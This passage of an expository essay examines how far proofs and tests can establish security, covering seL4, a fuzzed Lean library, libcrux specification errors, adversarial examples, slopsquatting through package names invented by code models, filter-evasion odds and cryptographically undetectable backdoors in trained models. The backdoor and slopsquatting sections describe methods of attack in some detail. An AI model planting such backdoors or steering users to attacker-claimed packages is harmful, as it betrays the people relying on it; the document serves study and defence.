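Böhme is a little harsh in writing that Spectre violates the information-flow property that researchers had proved for the seL4 kernel five years earlier, because the theorem explicitly excluded timing channels. Another leak in seL4 is more embarrassing because it didn't involve timing. When the team wrote up the proof, they warned that it could miss a processor register that the kernel never reads and doesn't clear when it switches between programs. They were thinking of a future version for new hardware. According to Murray and van Oorschot, a colleague, Anna Lyons, found such a leak in less than a month on the platform the team had verified. The processor kept a small piece of state to help programs share memory. The kernel never used this state, so the team had left it out of their hardware model. The kernel didn't clear it either, so one program could conceivably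 use it to signal to another. The team then set out to prove, using a much more detailed model of the processor, that they had missed nothing else of the kind.

Chlipala's 2018 article responds to Spectre by arguing that specifications should attach a time to every observable action, and that proofs should cover the hardware and software together. The description of the processor's instructions then becomes an internal detail, like the layout of a table inside a program, and a serious mistake in it would make the proof for the whole system fail. Such a proof could catch Spectre, because guessing ahead is part of the processor's design. Chlipala grants that the modelling has to stop somewhere, and the proof would miss row-hammer unless somebody also modelled how charge leaks between memory cells.

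### Parts that no theorem covers

Few programs come with proofs for everything in them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a data-compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. One of the main theorems covers any data *d* smaller than a gigabyte:

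decompress(compress(*d*)) = *d*.

The attempt relied on *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the work with the code but not its theorems or documentation, in case knowing about the proofs made it give up early. Its 16 fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours.

They found no memory fault in the verified code, but they did find a buffer overflow in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on while it runs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n was 2^64 − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and the program could write far beyond them. A 156-byte ZIP file that gave a false size for its contents triggered the overflow.

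The fuzzers also crashed the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which the agents had proved no theorems. That code read the size stated in the file and tried to allocate that much memory without comparing it with the file's actual size. A tiny archive with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program.

The runtime belongs to lean-zip's *trusted computing base*, the hardware and software that people assume to work when they argue that a system is secure. Chlipala's argument holds when a proof covers the whole system, but lean-zip's proofs covered the compression code and assumed that the runtime worked. The runtime contained the kind of flaw that the argument is supposed to rule out.

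The theorem above is also weak because it covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send some other file. Any theorem that restricts its inputs has this kind of weakness. The theorem therefore can't explain the verified code's good record on malformed files, which Claude attributed largely to Lean's type system. That record is impressive, but it comes from fuzzing, which provides evidence only about the states that the fuzzers reached.

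### When the specification is wrong

A useful specification always forbids something, though not necessarily the right thing. In February 2026 a public dispute broke out over libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. The library includes ML-KEM, a standard method for two computers to agree on a secret key, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

People had already found faults in the library's unverified code. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) describes a fallback routine that gave wrong results on some processors, causing the library to produce incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. On 5 February, the consultancy Symbolic Software published five more vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries.

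Bhargavan (2026) responded for Cryspen a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He wrote that verification eliminates whole classes of bugs from the code it covers, and that bugs keep appearing in the unverified pieces around that code. He described libcrux as a young library whose documentation states which parts Cryspen has verified, and wrote that so far "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also acknowledged problems with HACL*, an older verified library he had helped build. In nine years of use, its developers had twice found mistakes in the specifications themselves and had to change both code and proofs.

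Symbolic Software took this as an invitation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports two errors in the specification of ML-KEM and a false statement in a proof. One of the specification errors is simple enough to check by hand. At one step, the standard requires the program to multiply a number x by 3329, divide by 2^d and round to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do this is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder:

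(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d.

Cryspen's specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329, rounded down. That is the correct number to add in the reverse operation, which divides by 3329. For x = 0 and d = 4, the specification gives 104, while the standard gives 0. The error had been there since August 2024.

The program itself used the correct formula, so it did not match its specification, and no valid proof could have shown that it did. Symbolic Software found that the default build settings made the proof checker accept the relevant proofs without checking them, while the project's status page listed them as complete.

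Symbolic Software blames Cryspen, not the method, for the gap between claims and results, which it calls "a choice". Before the three findings, Bhargavan had written that Cryspen was revising its documentation to be more precise. Symbolic Software also complains that Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes, then adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively with the company and to be patient while it investigates.

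*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's longer study, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, though the two projects differed considerably in how clearly they stated what they had verified and whether they ran their proofs automatically.

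Cryspen could have caught the mismatch by running its own proofs. But if its programmers had copied the wrong constant into the program as well, the proofs would have succeeded, and the library would have disagreed with the standard on many inputs to that step. Chlipala's argument would still have held, because even a wrong formula rules out nearly everything an intruder's code might do. That isn't enough for cryptography, whose users depend on getting exactly the right numbers.

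### Doubt concentrated on the assumptions

People who verify software for a living know all this, and reply that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions", a phrase Murray and van Oorschot quote from Herley and van Oorschot. Murray and van Oorschot also quote Gerwin Klein, who explained in 2009 that the proof of seL4 takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". Anyone who wants to attack or audit the kernel has to look at what remains.

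The record of seL4 supports this. *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, since the kernel's developers completed the correctness proof in 2009. Over the same period, they have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including its startup code, and in their assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. Bugs in HACL* and lean-zip have followed much the same pattern.

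For certain configurations, the developers have proved that the C code does exactly what the specification requires and that the machine code matches the C. They have also proved that the kernel stops programs from changing data without authorisation, taking over one another's resources, or learning what they shouldn't. They caution that not every property has been proved for every processor, and that the security theorems hold only if the system's builder configures it correctly. For instance, if two components are supposed to be isolated, neither may have permission to write to the other. The developers acknowledge that users may expect things of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. They still test the verified code to check whether the specification describes what they wanted.

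AI has made the proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify the machine code of Signal's protocol library. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checks. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves, which people have to check. The theorems include *forward secrecy*, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. Here the specification includes both the security requirement and a description of what the attacker has stolen.

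Those theorems also depend on Lean's *kernel*, the program that checks its proofs, and AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities there too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel that comes with a proof of its own consistency. That kernel still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, so Lean's developers produced another version in Rust. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to exist in Rust's as well, so a proof that passes both kernels is much safer to rely on. Some assumptions remain, such as the consistency of set theory, but that one would be hard for an attacker to exploit.

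A list of assumptions is useful to attackers too. Böhme quotes the security researcher Dorothy Denning's observation that the most common and successful attacks on systems with a security model violate the model's assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot add that whoever writes the proof is tempted to make it easier by assuming a weaker attacker.

### Security relative to a threat model

Let M be the set of adversaries that a threat model allows, and let Prot(P, A) mean that the stated protections hold when program P runs in the presence of adversary A. Then P is secure relative to M if

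for every adversary A in M: Prot(P, A).

This has the same form as the definition of correctness, with adversaries in place of inputs, and it can be part of a specification. Once somebody has fixed M and the protections, security is a kind of correctness. Michael notes that researchers already treat it this way for cryptographic code, where they routinely verify that running time does not depend on secrets.

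No proof can establish that M includes everyone who will attack. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* distinguishes the gap between the specification and the program from the gap between the world and the specification. Proofs can close only the first. Böhme compares missing security requirements to black swans, because people often discover that a requirement was missing only when an attacker exploits the omission. For example, when someone cropped a credit card number out of a screenshot on a Google Pixel phone and shared the result, the recipient could recover the original picture. A test of whether the cropped picture looked right would have found nothing wrong.

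Security also depends on the hardware and on the other programs on the machine, so two people running the same verified program can need different theorems about it.

Even a user with a more lenient threat model can be left without a theorem that applies. The proof that seL4 keeps secrets assumes that the kernel is not passing on hardware *interrupts*, the signals devices send when they need the processor to respond, because those signals can carry information between programs. Murray and van Oorschot consider a system whose components all come from trusted authors. Its owner might accept a leak through interrupts and only want the kernel to keep the programs' memory separate. The kernel very probably does this with interrupts on, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and when Murray and van Oorschot wrote, nobody had proved a version that did.

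## What a trained model's specification is, and which failures are security failures

Chlipala argues that proving a program correct against its specification keeps out intruders. A trained model has examples instead of a written specification, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for the model to be correct.

### Three candidates

One could compare a trained model with what its makers want, with its training data and objective, or with its test set.

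The developers of a model that reads road signs want it to identify every sign that a careful driver could identify. People use this standard when they call an answer wrong, and it applies to every picture. But nobody can check the model against it mechanically, because "a careful driver could identify it" is not a formula. The developers may not even have decided what the model should do with a sign half covered by stickers.

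The training data and objective are precise. Suppose the examples are (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and ℓ(h(x), y) is the loss when the model h answers h(x) and the label is y. Training tries to make the average loss

(ℓ(h(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(h(xₙ), yₙ)) / n

as small as possible. This is only a partial specification. CIFAR-10, a collection that researchers often use, has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, horses and ships. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255, so there are about 10^7398 possible pictures, and the data give the right answer for 50,000 of them. A lookup table that stored those answers and returned "frog" for everything else would get a perfect score.

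A test set exposes the lookup table because it contains pictures that the table has never stored. Once developers choose a pass mark, say 90%, a model either passes or fails. But the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, and Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) point out in *SoK* that the usual guarantee of learning theory covers only the average loss on inputs from that source. A model could get all of those inputs right and still be wrong on inputs that the source would never produce, which an attacker can supply.

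A model can pass its test and still fail badly by its makers' standard. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a common type of image classifier on CIFAR-10 that got 94.1% of the test pictures right. They then changed each of the 3,072 numbers in each test picture by at most 8. At each of 100 steps, their attack computed how a small change to each number would affect the model's answer, then adjusted the numbers slightly to push that answer towards a wrong label. A person would still see the same frog or ship, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.7%.

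The model with the higher test score can even be the more fragile one. Crawford and colleagues produced another classifier by *adversarial training*, which means altering the training pictures in this way and teaching the model to classify them correctly. It scored lower than the first classifier on the ordinary test, at 87.8%, but it scored 61.6% under the attack that left the first classifier with 0.7%.

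### Why the proofs stop here

Some properties of a classifier are easy to state, such as always returning one of ten labels. By Chlipala's argument, proving even this property for the whole system would rule out code injection. But the attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier injects no code. The program performs exactly the calculation its programmers wrote and returns one of the ten permitted labels.

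A theorem that ruled out the attack would have to refer to the correct label, which requires a definition of what a frog looks like. A definition precise enough for a proof checker would almost be a program that recognises frogs, so anyone who had one would have little need to train a model.

Even with such a definition, the proof would fail because the classifier misclassifies frogs. Engineers could verify the camera software and the braking software, but the learned component between them would still violate the specification. People can prove narrower properties, such as that no small change to one picture alters the model's answer, but someone still has to look at the picture and decide whether that answer is right.

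*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) says that machine learning has failed to catch up with the practices of formal verification. It cites Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell", which applies to many tasks that people do without being able to state the rules. It proposes building specialised systems, which are easier to specify, and setting explicit rules for governing those that remain hard to specify. Specialisation should help more with a general-purpose chatbot, whose makers can't list everything it is for, than with a road-sign reader, which already has only one task.

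### Two accounts of adversarial examples

Researchers disagree about why small changes fool these models, and their explanations bear on what kind of failure this is.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the models have learned something true. By a *feature* they mean any function f that assigns a number to a picture, such as how furry it looks. Suppose there are two classes, and the label y is 1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature is *useful* if it tends to agree with the label:

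average of y · f(x) > 0.

It is *robust* if it still tends to agree after an adversary has made the most damaging change δ within some limit:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

Some features are useful but not robust. For example, faint pixel patterns that people don't notice might differ reliably between cats and dogs. The training objective rewards a model for using any useful feature, whether fur or a faint pattern. An attacker can then reverse the pattern without changing the fur.

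Ilyas and colleagues tested this with an experiment on mislabelled pictures:

1. Take a training picture, say of a dog, and choose a new label, say "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly, so that an ordinary classifier calls it a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Put the altered picture into a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new model on that set alone, and test it on ordinary pictures with their true labels.

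In one version they chose each new label at random. In another they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". They did this for CIFAR-10 and for a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
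| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The results for the fixed rule are the most surprising, because a model that learned what people see in those pictures would call real dogs cats and score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, the new model must have learned from the faint patterns that the attack added, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures of cats. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got somewhat lower figures, 62.0% and 33.4%.

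If this account is right, the model meets the specification it was trained on. It learned patterns that predict the labels both in training and in ordinary use. Its makers wanted it to rely on the patterns that people use, but neither the data nor the objective required this. The compiler that deleted the code for erasing a password also met its written standard.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, see adversarial examples as ordinary errors. Suppose someone adds random noise to a picture many times, and a model gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Suppose also that the model is *linear*, so that a flat boundary separates the pictures it gets right from those it gets wrong. Then only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction and the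 error rate is μ, the distance from the original picture to the boundary is

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability μ. For μ = 0.01 that value is about −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23.

The noisy copies are much further away, typically 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54, from the original, because noise pushes in all 3,072 directions at once. So a linear model that errs on only 1% of random changes of size 5.54 must also err on some change of size 0.23, which is 24 times smaller. An attacker can use a smaller change by putting all of it into the direction that affects the model's output, while nearly all of the noise goes in directions that have no effect.

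Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula fits them. For most of the test pictures, the nearest error that their attack found was at roughly the predicted distance. With one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the noisy copies came out as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189, while a typical noisy copy was 31.4 away. (An attack that accepted any wrong label found one at only 0.024.)

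For the noisy copies themselves, there is a theorem that holds for every model. If a model errs on a share μ of the copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No boundary shape can do better than a flat one.

On this account, the failure starts as a correctness failure. The makers wanted the model to handle noisy pictures, but it gets some of them wrong even with no attacker present. The attacker only finds the nearest error. Ford and colleagues conclude that a model can't be secure in the worst case until it stops making mistakes on randomly corrupted pictures. This is hard to achieve. A model they trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures got 99.9% of the training pictures right but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise.

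The two accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. Ford and colleagues take the error rate as given and explain why the errors are so close. Ilyas and colleagues explain what the attacker changes. Ordinary error alone doesn't explain the mislabelled pictures, since there is no reason to expect random mistakes to teach a new model to recognise cats. The accounts differ more about the remedy. Ford and colleagues would reduce errors on noisy inputs, whereas Ilyas and colleagues think that training has to incorporate people's own sense of which patterns count, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

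### Evidence since 2025

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no widely accepted explanation for adversarial examples. They propose that the cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then can't all be at right angles, so activating one also slightly activates others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, so this interference stays small, but an attacker can nudge many features at once so that the small effects add up.

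In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made a network more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for a real image classifier, because nobody knows how to control superposition in one. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also attributes attacks to this interference. This explanation is compatible with the experiment on mislabelled pictures, since the interfering features can be useful.

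Crawford and colleagues found more than one kind of adversarial example. They took altered pictures that had fooled one classifier and tested them on four others, trained the same way from different random starting points. If the others also reacted strongly, the attack had probably used patterns in the data, but if they barely reacted, it had exploited a quirk of one model, which Crawford and colleagues call an *adversarial bug*. When the attack could change each number in a picture by at most 1, about 64% of its successes were at or near the "bug" end of their scale. When it could change each number by up to 8, only 0.2% were. They caution that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds.

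Whether a failure comes from a quirk of one model or a pattern in the data affects how it can be repaired. Retraining from a new starting point would probably remove a quirk, but the model would learn a pattern in the data again. The source also matters to an attacker who can't see inside the target, because an example that uses patterns in the data can be developed on another model and then used on the target.

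Whether the failure is one of correctness or of security doesn't depend on its cause. The classifier is incorrect by its makers' standard because it gives answers they don't want, even if it is as good as the data and objective required. It is also insecure if an adversary within the threat model can use those answers to compromise something the makers meant to protect.

### Reliability, robustness and safety

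Security overlaps with three other properties, and people often use the words interchangeably.

| Property | What it requires | A failure in a road-sign reader |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system keeps working in the conditions its makers planned for | It misreads an ordinary sign once in a while |
| Robustness to changed conditions | It keeps working when conditions change, though nobody changed them to cause a failure | It misreads signs after the factory fits a different camera |
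| Security | Stated protections hold against an adversary with stated knowledge and powers | Someone marks a sign so that cars misread it |
| Safety | The system doesn't cause serious harm, whatever the reason | A car runs a stop sign and hits someone |

The different camera is an example from *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018). Even smaller changes can matter. Ford and colleagues describe a classifier that got 57% of very noisy photographs right, but only 10% after JPEG compression, a common way to shrink image files. People can hardly see the difference, and nobody designed JPEG to fool a classifier. Researchers also use the term *adversarial robustness* for resistance to changes that an attacker chooses, and in the table's terms this resistance belongs under security.

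Safety is about consequences, so a failure in any of the other three can also be a safety failure. Worn paint, a new camera or a vandal can all lead to the same crash. But a security failure may involve no physical danger and no wrong answer. Papernot and colleagues count exposing a model's training data, such as patients' records, as an attack on confidentiality. A medical model could diagnose every patient correctly and still let an outsider recover someone's record from it.

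### A misread sign and an altered one

Suppose a self-driving car passes a warning sign that hardly appears in the training data, and the model mistakes it for something else. This is a failure of reliability, or of robustness if the makers never planned for that sign. It may also be a safety failure if the car has no other safeguard. It isn't a security failure, because no attacker caused it.

Now suppose that someone puts a few marks on the same sign to make the model misread it. The model may give the same wrong answer as before, and even the picture could be the same, since chance scratches might have left identical marks. To tell whether this was a security failure, one has to know how the input came about as well as what the input and output were.

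The makers can estimate how often cars meet the rare sign, and may decide that the risk is acceptable. They can't make that estimate for the altered sign, because the attacker decides how many signs to alter and at which junctions.

An attacker can also succeed without causing the model to make a mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if someone replaces a stop sign with a real yield sign, the model should read it as a yield sign. The model is correct by its makers' standard, but the junction is dangerous. A car with a map of known stop signs could detect both this swap and an attack that makes the model misread a stop sign, which is a reason to assess the car's security as well as the model's.

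### Invented package names

Programmers use *packages*, bundles of other people's code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models that write code sometimes recommend a package that doesn't exist. At first this is a harmless reliability failure, because the installation stops with an error message and the programmer looks for something else.

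But anyone with an email address can claim an unused name on these registries, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask a model many programming questions, note the names it invents, and publish malicious packages under them. The next programmer who follows the model's advice will run the attacker's code. *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) traces the attack to Bar Lanyado's 2023 work and the name *slopsquatting* to a conversation with Seth Larson in April 2025.

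The model gives the same answer before and after the attack. The attacker changes only the circumstances in which the answer takes effect, not the model's parameters, its training data or the user's prompt.

The attack depends on predicting which package names a model will invent. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026) reports that when researchers ran the same prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time. In April 2026, Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026). Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, and all five models invented the same 104 names. More than half of those names differed from a real package's name by one character. Churilov estimates that an attacker could run a similar survey for about $1,160.

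The error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Two models could each make a million package recommendations and name a nonexistent package in 40,000 of them, an error rate of 4%. If the first model invents a new name every time, an attacker who registers ten names will catch at most ten installations. If the second keeps inventing the same ten names, the attacker can register those and catch all 40,000.

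Both programs and programmers have acted on these recommendations. Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado published a harmless package under the invented name `huggingface-cli`, which was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes claiming the name `react-codeshift` in January 2026, when 237 code repositories already contained instructions telling AI agents to install it. The empty package then began to receive downloads. Kovacs (2026) reports in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* that researchers used invented names to run code through popular AI assistants.

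Registrations are still rare. Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Researchers or defenders, who also reserve such names, may have registered some of the others. But by the definition of security used here, a programmer who installs whatever the model recommends is insecure as soon as an attacker can predict and claim the name, even if nobody has done so yet.

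An obvious specification is that a model may recommend only packages that exist. Recommending an invented name violates it until an attacker registers a package under that name, and then the same recommendation meets the specification. Churilov notes that such registrations can also corrupt a method for stopping models from inventing names, because the method uses the registry to determine which names are real.

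## Why a test score does not bound what an attacker can do

Two language models that invent package names equally often can differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. More generally, a test score measures how often a model fails on inputs from a particular source, but an attacker can use other inputs.

### Average case and worst case

Let h be a model and D the source of its ordinary inputs. D is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the right answer. To count mistakes, let the loss ℓ(h(x), y) be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The *average-case error* is

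R(h) = E [ ℓ(h(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

E stands for the expected value, the average over a very large number of draws. A test set drawn from D gives an estimate of R(h). The first CIFAR-10 classifier got 94.1% of its test pictures right, so its average-case error is about 5.9%.

Now suppose that an adversary sees each x and may replace it with any input x′ from an allowed set A(x). The *worst-case error* is

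R_adv(h) = E [ max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(h(x′), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

The maximum is 1 if even one input in A(x) fools the model. The threat model determines what A(x) contains, and researchers usually choose it so that y is the right answer for every input in A(x). In the attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier, A(x) contained every picture that differed from x by at most 8 in each of its 3,072 numbers. For each test picture, A(x) therefore contained up to about 10^3780 pictures.

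Nobody can try every input available to an attacker, and *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* notes that finding the most damaging one is intractable for most interesting models. Attackers use approximate searches instead, which usually work because any input that fools the model is enough. The attack left the first classifier with 0.7% accuracy, so its worst-case error is at least 99.3%. The adversarially trained classifier kept 61.6% accuracy, so its worst-case error is at least 38.4%, and a better attack might raise that lower bound.

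Since the adversary may also leave x alone, the two quantities satisfy

R(h) ≤ R_adv(h) ≤ 1.

Without further assumptions, the average-case error R(h) gives no upper bound below 1 on the worst-case error. Even if R(h) is 0, the worst-case error is 1 when every ordinary input has a neighbour in its allowed set that the model gets wrong.

### Lower and upper bounds

Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017) that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs that make a model fail. A tester who finds n such inputs knows that at least n exist. Security needs an upper bound, so that we know at most n exist.

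They separate two choices, whether to test or verify a model and which inputs to consider.

| | Inputs from the usual source | Inputs an attacker might send |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test accuracy | Accuracy under known attacks |
| Verification | Statistical learning theory | What a security guarantee requires |

Machine learning developers have mostly relied on test accuracy. Testing against known attacks is better, but a model that withstands a quick attack may fail against a slower, more thorough one. Statistical learning theory can show that the error rate on new inputs is unlikely to exceed some threshold, but these upper bounds cover only inputs from the same source as the training data, and they are often too loose for engineers to use.

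Goodfellow and Papernot also observed that the models of 2017 broke so easily that testing was enough to expose their flaws. They expected testing to become less adequate as defences improved, because testers would be less likely to find the remaining failures.

### Three calculations

Suppose that a company puts a filter in front of a chatbot to block harmful requests. It draws 1,000 harmful requests at random from past traffic, and the filter blocks them all. If the filter's true failure rate on such requests is p, the chance of this clean result is

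(1 − p)^1000.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

That upper bound is real, but it applies only to requests drawn the same way as the test requests. An attacker might write the request in a cipher that hardly ever appears in past traffic, and the filter could fail on every such request without affecting the test result. The bound also limits the failure rate, not the number of inputs that fail. If a program accepts any 32-bit number, 0.3% of its possible inputs is nearly 13 million.

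The second calculation is about persistence. If each attempt to get past the filter succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

A filter with that failure rate also has a 37% chance of passing the company's test without a failure. The table compares the company's test with an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts, which is easy with a script.

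| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result in 1,000 tests | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10% |

A filter that fails once in 10,000 attempts will usually get a perfect score, and will then probably let this attacker through.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same request, sending that request 10,000 times is no better than sending it once, so the table overstates the risk from an attacker who only repeats a request. An attacker who learns from each refusal does better than one who guesses at random, and the table understates that risk.

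In the third example, the attacker doesn't guess at all. A program for an electronic lock reads a 32-bit card number, and a programmer has left this in the code:

```c
if (card == 2718281828u) {
    open_door();
}
```

One card number out of 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) opens the door to a stranger. A million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of hitting it, but anyone who reads the code can find it in seconds. The average-case error over random card numbers is about 2 in 10 billion, while the worst-case error is 1 if the attacker may present any card.

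A trained model has no such line to read, but an attacker who has its parameters can use them to find bad inputs, as in the attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier. A defender with the same access could run the same search before releasing the model.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows its secret control a model's answers. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that sometimes even full access to a model doesn't help a defender detect a backdoor.

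In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on applications it withheld from the company and finds it accurate. But the company has built the model so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, will get it approved. The company can then charge applicants for making that change.

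The first construction uses a *digital signature*, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, though anyone can check it. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats a few digits of each application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's decision; otherwise the decision stands. An honest application will almost never contain a valid signature, and anyone without the key would have to forge one.

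The altered model therefore has practically the same test accuracy as the original, and nobody can efficiently tell the two apart just by sending inputs and looking at the answers. Seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help an outsider doctor a new one. The construction works for any model and assumes only that *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also depends on them. However, someone who can read the model may notice the signature checker, because this construction doesn't hide it.

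The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every parameter, but it works only for simpler models. One of them computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random and stay fixed, while training sets the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company runs the standard training algorithm on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers, choosing each gᵢ so that its dot product with a secret vector k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the model's answer.

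Someone who doesn't know k can't efficiently tell the vectors from ordinary random ones without solving problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard enough to build encryption on. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another simple network, based on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA. The lattice-based backdoor has a weakness that the signature version lacks. Anyone who sees an application before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other to get k, and then use k on any application.

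The result depends on assumptions that nobody has proved, and "undetectable" means only that no test can find the backdoor in a reasonable time. The second construction covers only networks whose first layer keeps its random initial values during training, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction a proof of concept.

Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust models, with a worst-case error of 0. Using the first construction, a dishonest trainer could add a signature checker to one of them, so that some small change to any input would produce a wrong answer. The worst-case error would then be 1, but no efficient test of the model's answers could distinguish the altered model from the original. A certificate of robustness therefore has to be based on more than the model's answers, such as its parameters or a record of its training.

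### Replies and partial remedies

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the stronger kind of hiding to a broader class of networks, including language models. It relies on *obfuscation*, a cryptographic way of scrambling a program so that it still works but reveals little about how it works. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this proof requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits. It also points out that Goldwasser and colleagues didn't analyse whether an attacker without the secret could find adversarial examples that work just as well. Ordinary image classifiers already have adversarial examples for nearly every picture, so a backdoor may give an attacker little they couldn't get anyway.

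Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, showed that an attacker can't get the same protection by controlling only the labels on the training examples, without tampering with the random numbers or the parameters. The model then has to learn from those labels which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

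Kaneko confirmed this on four language models. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. When finding the secret meant solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. But the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to get before an attack. The theorem also covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

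A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider three ways.

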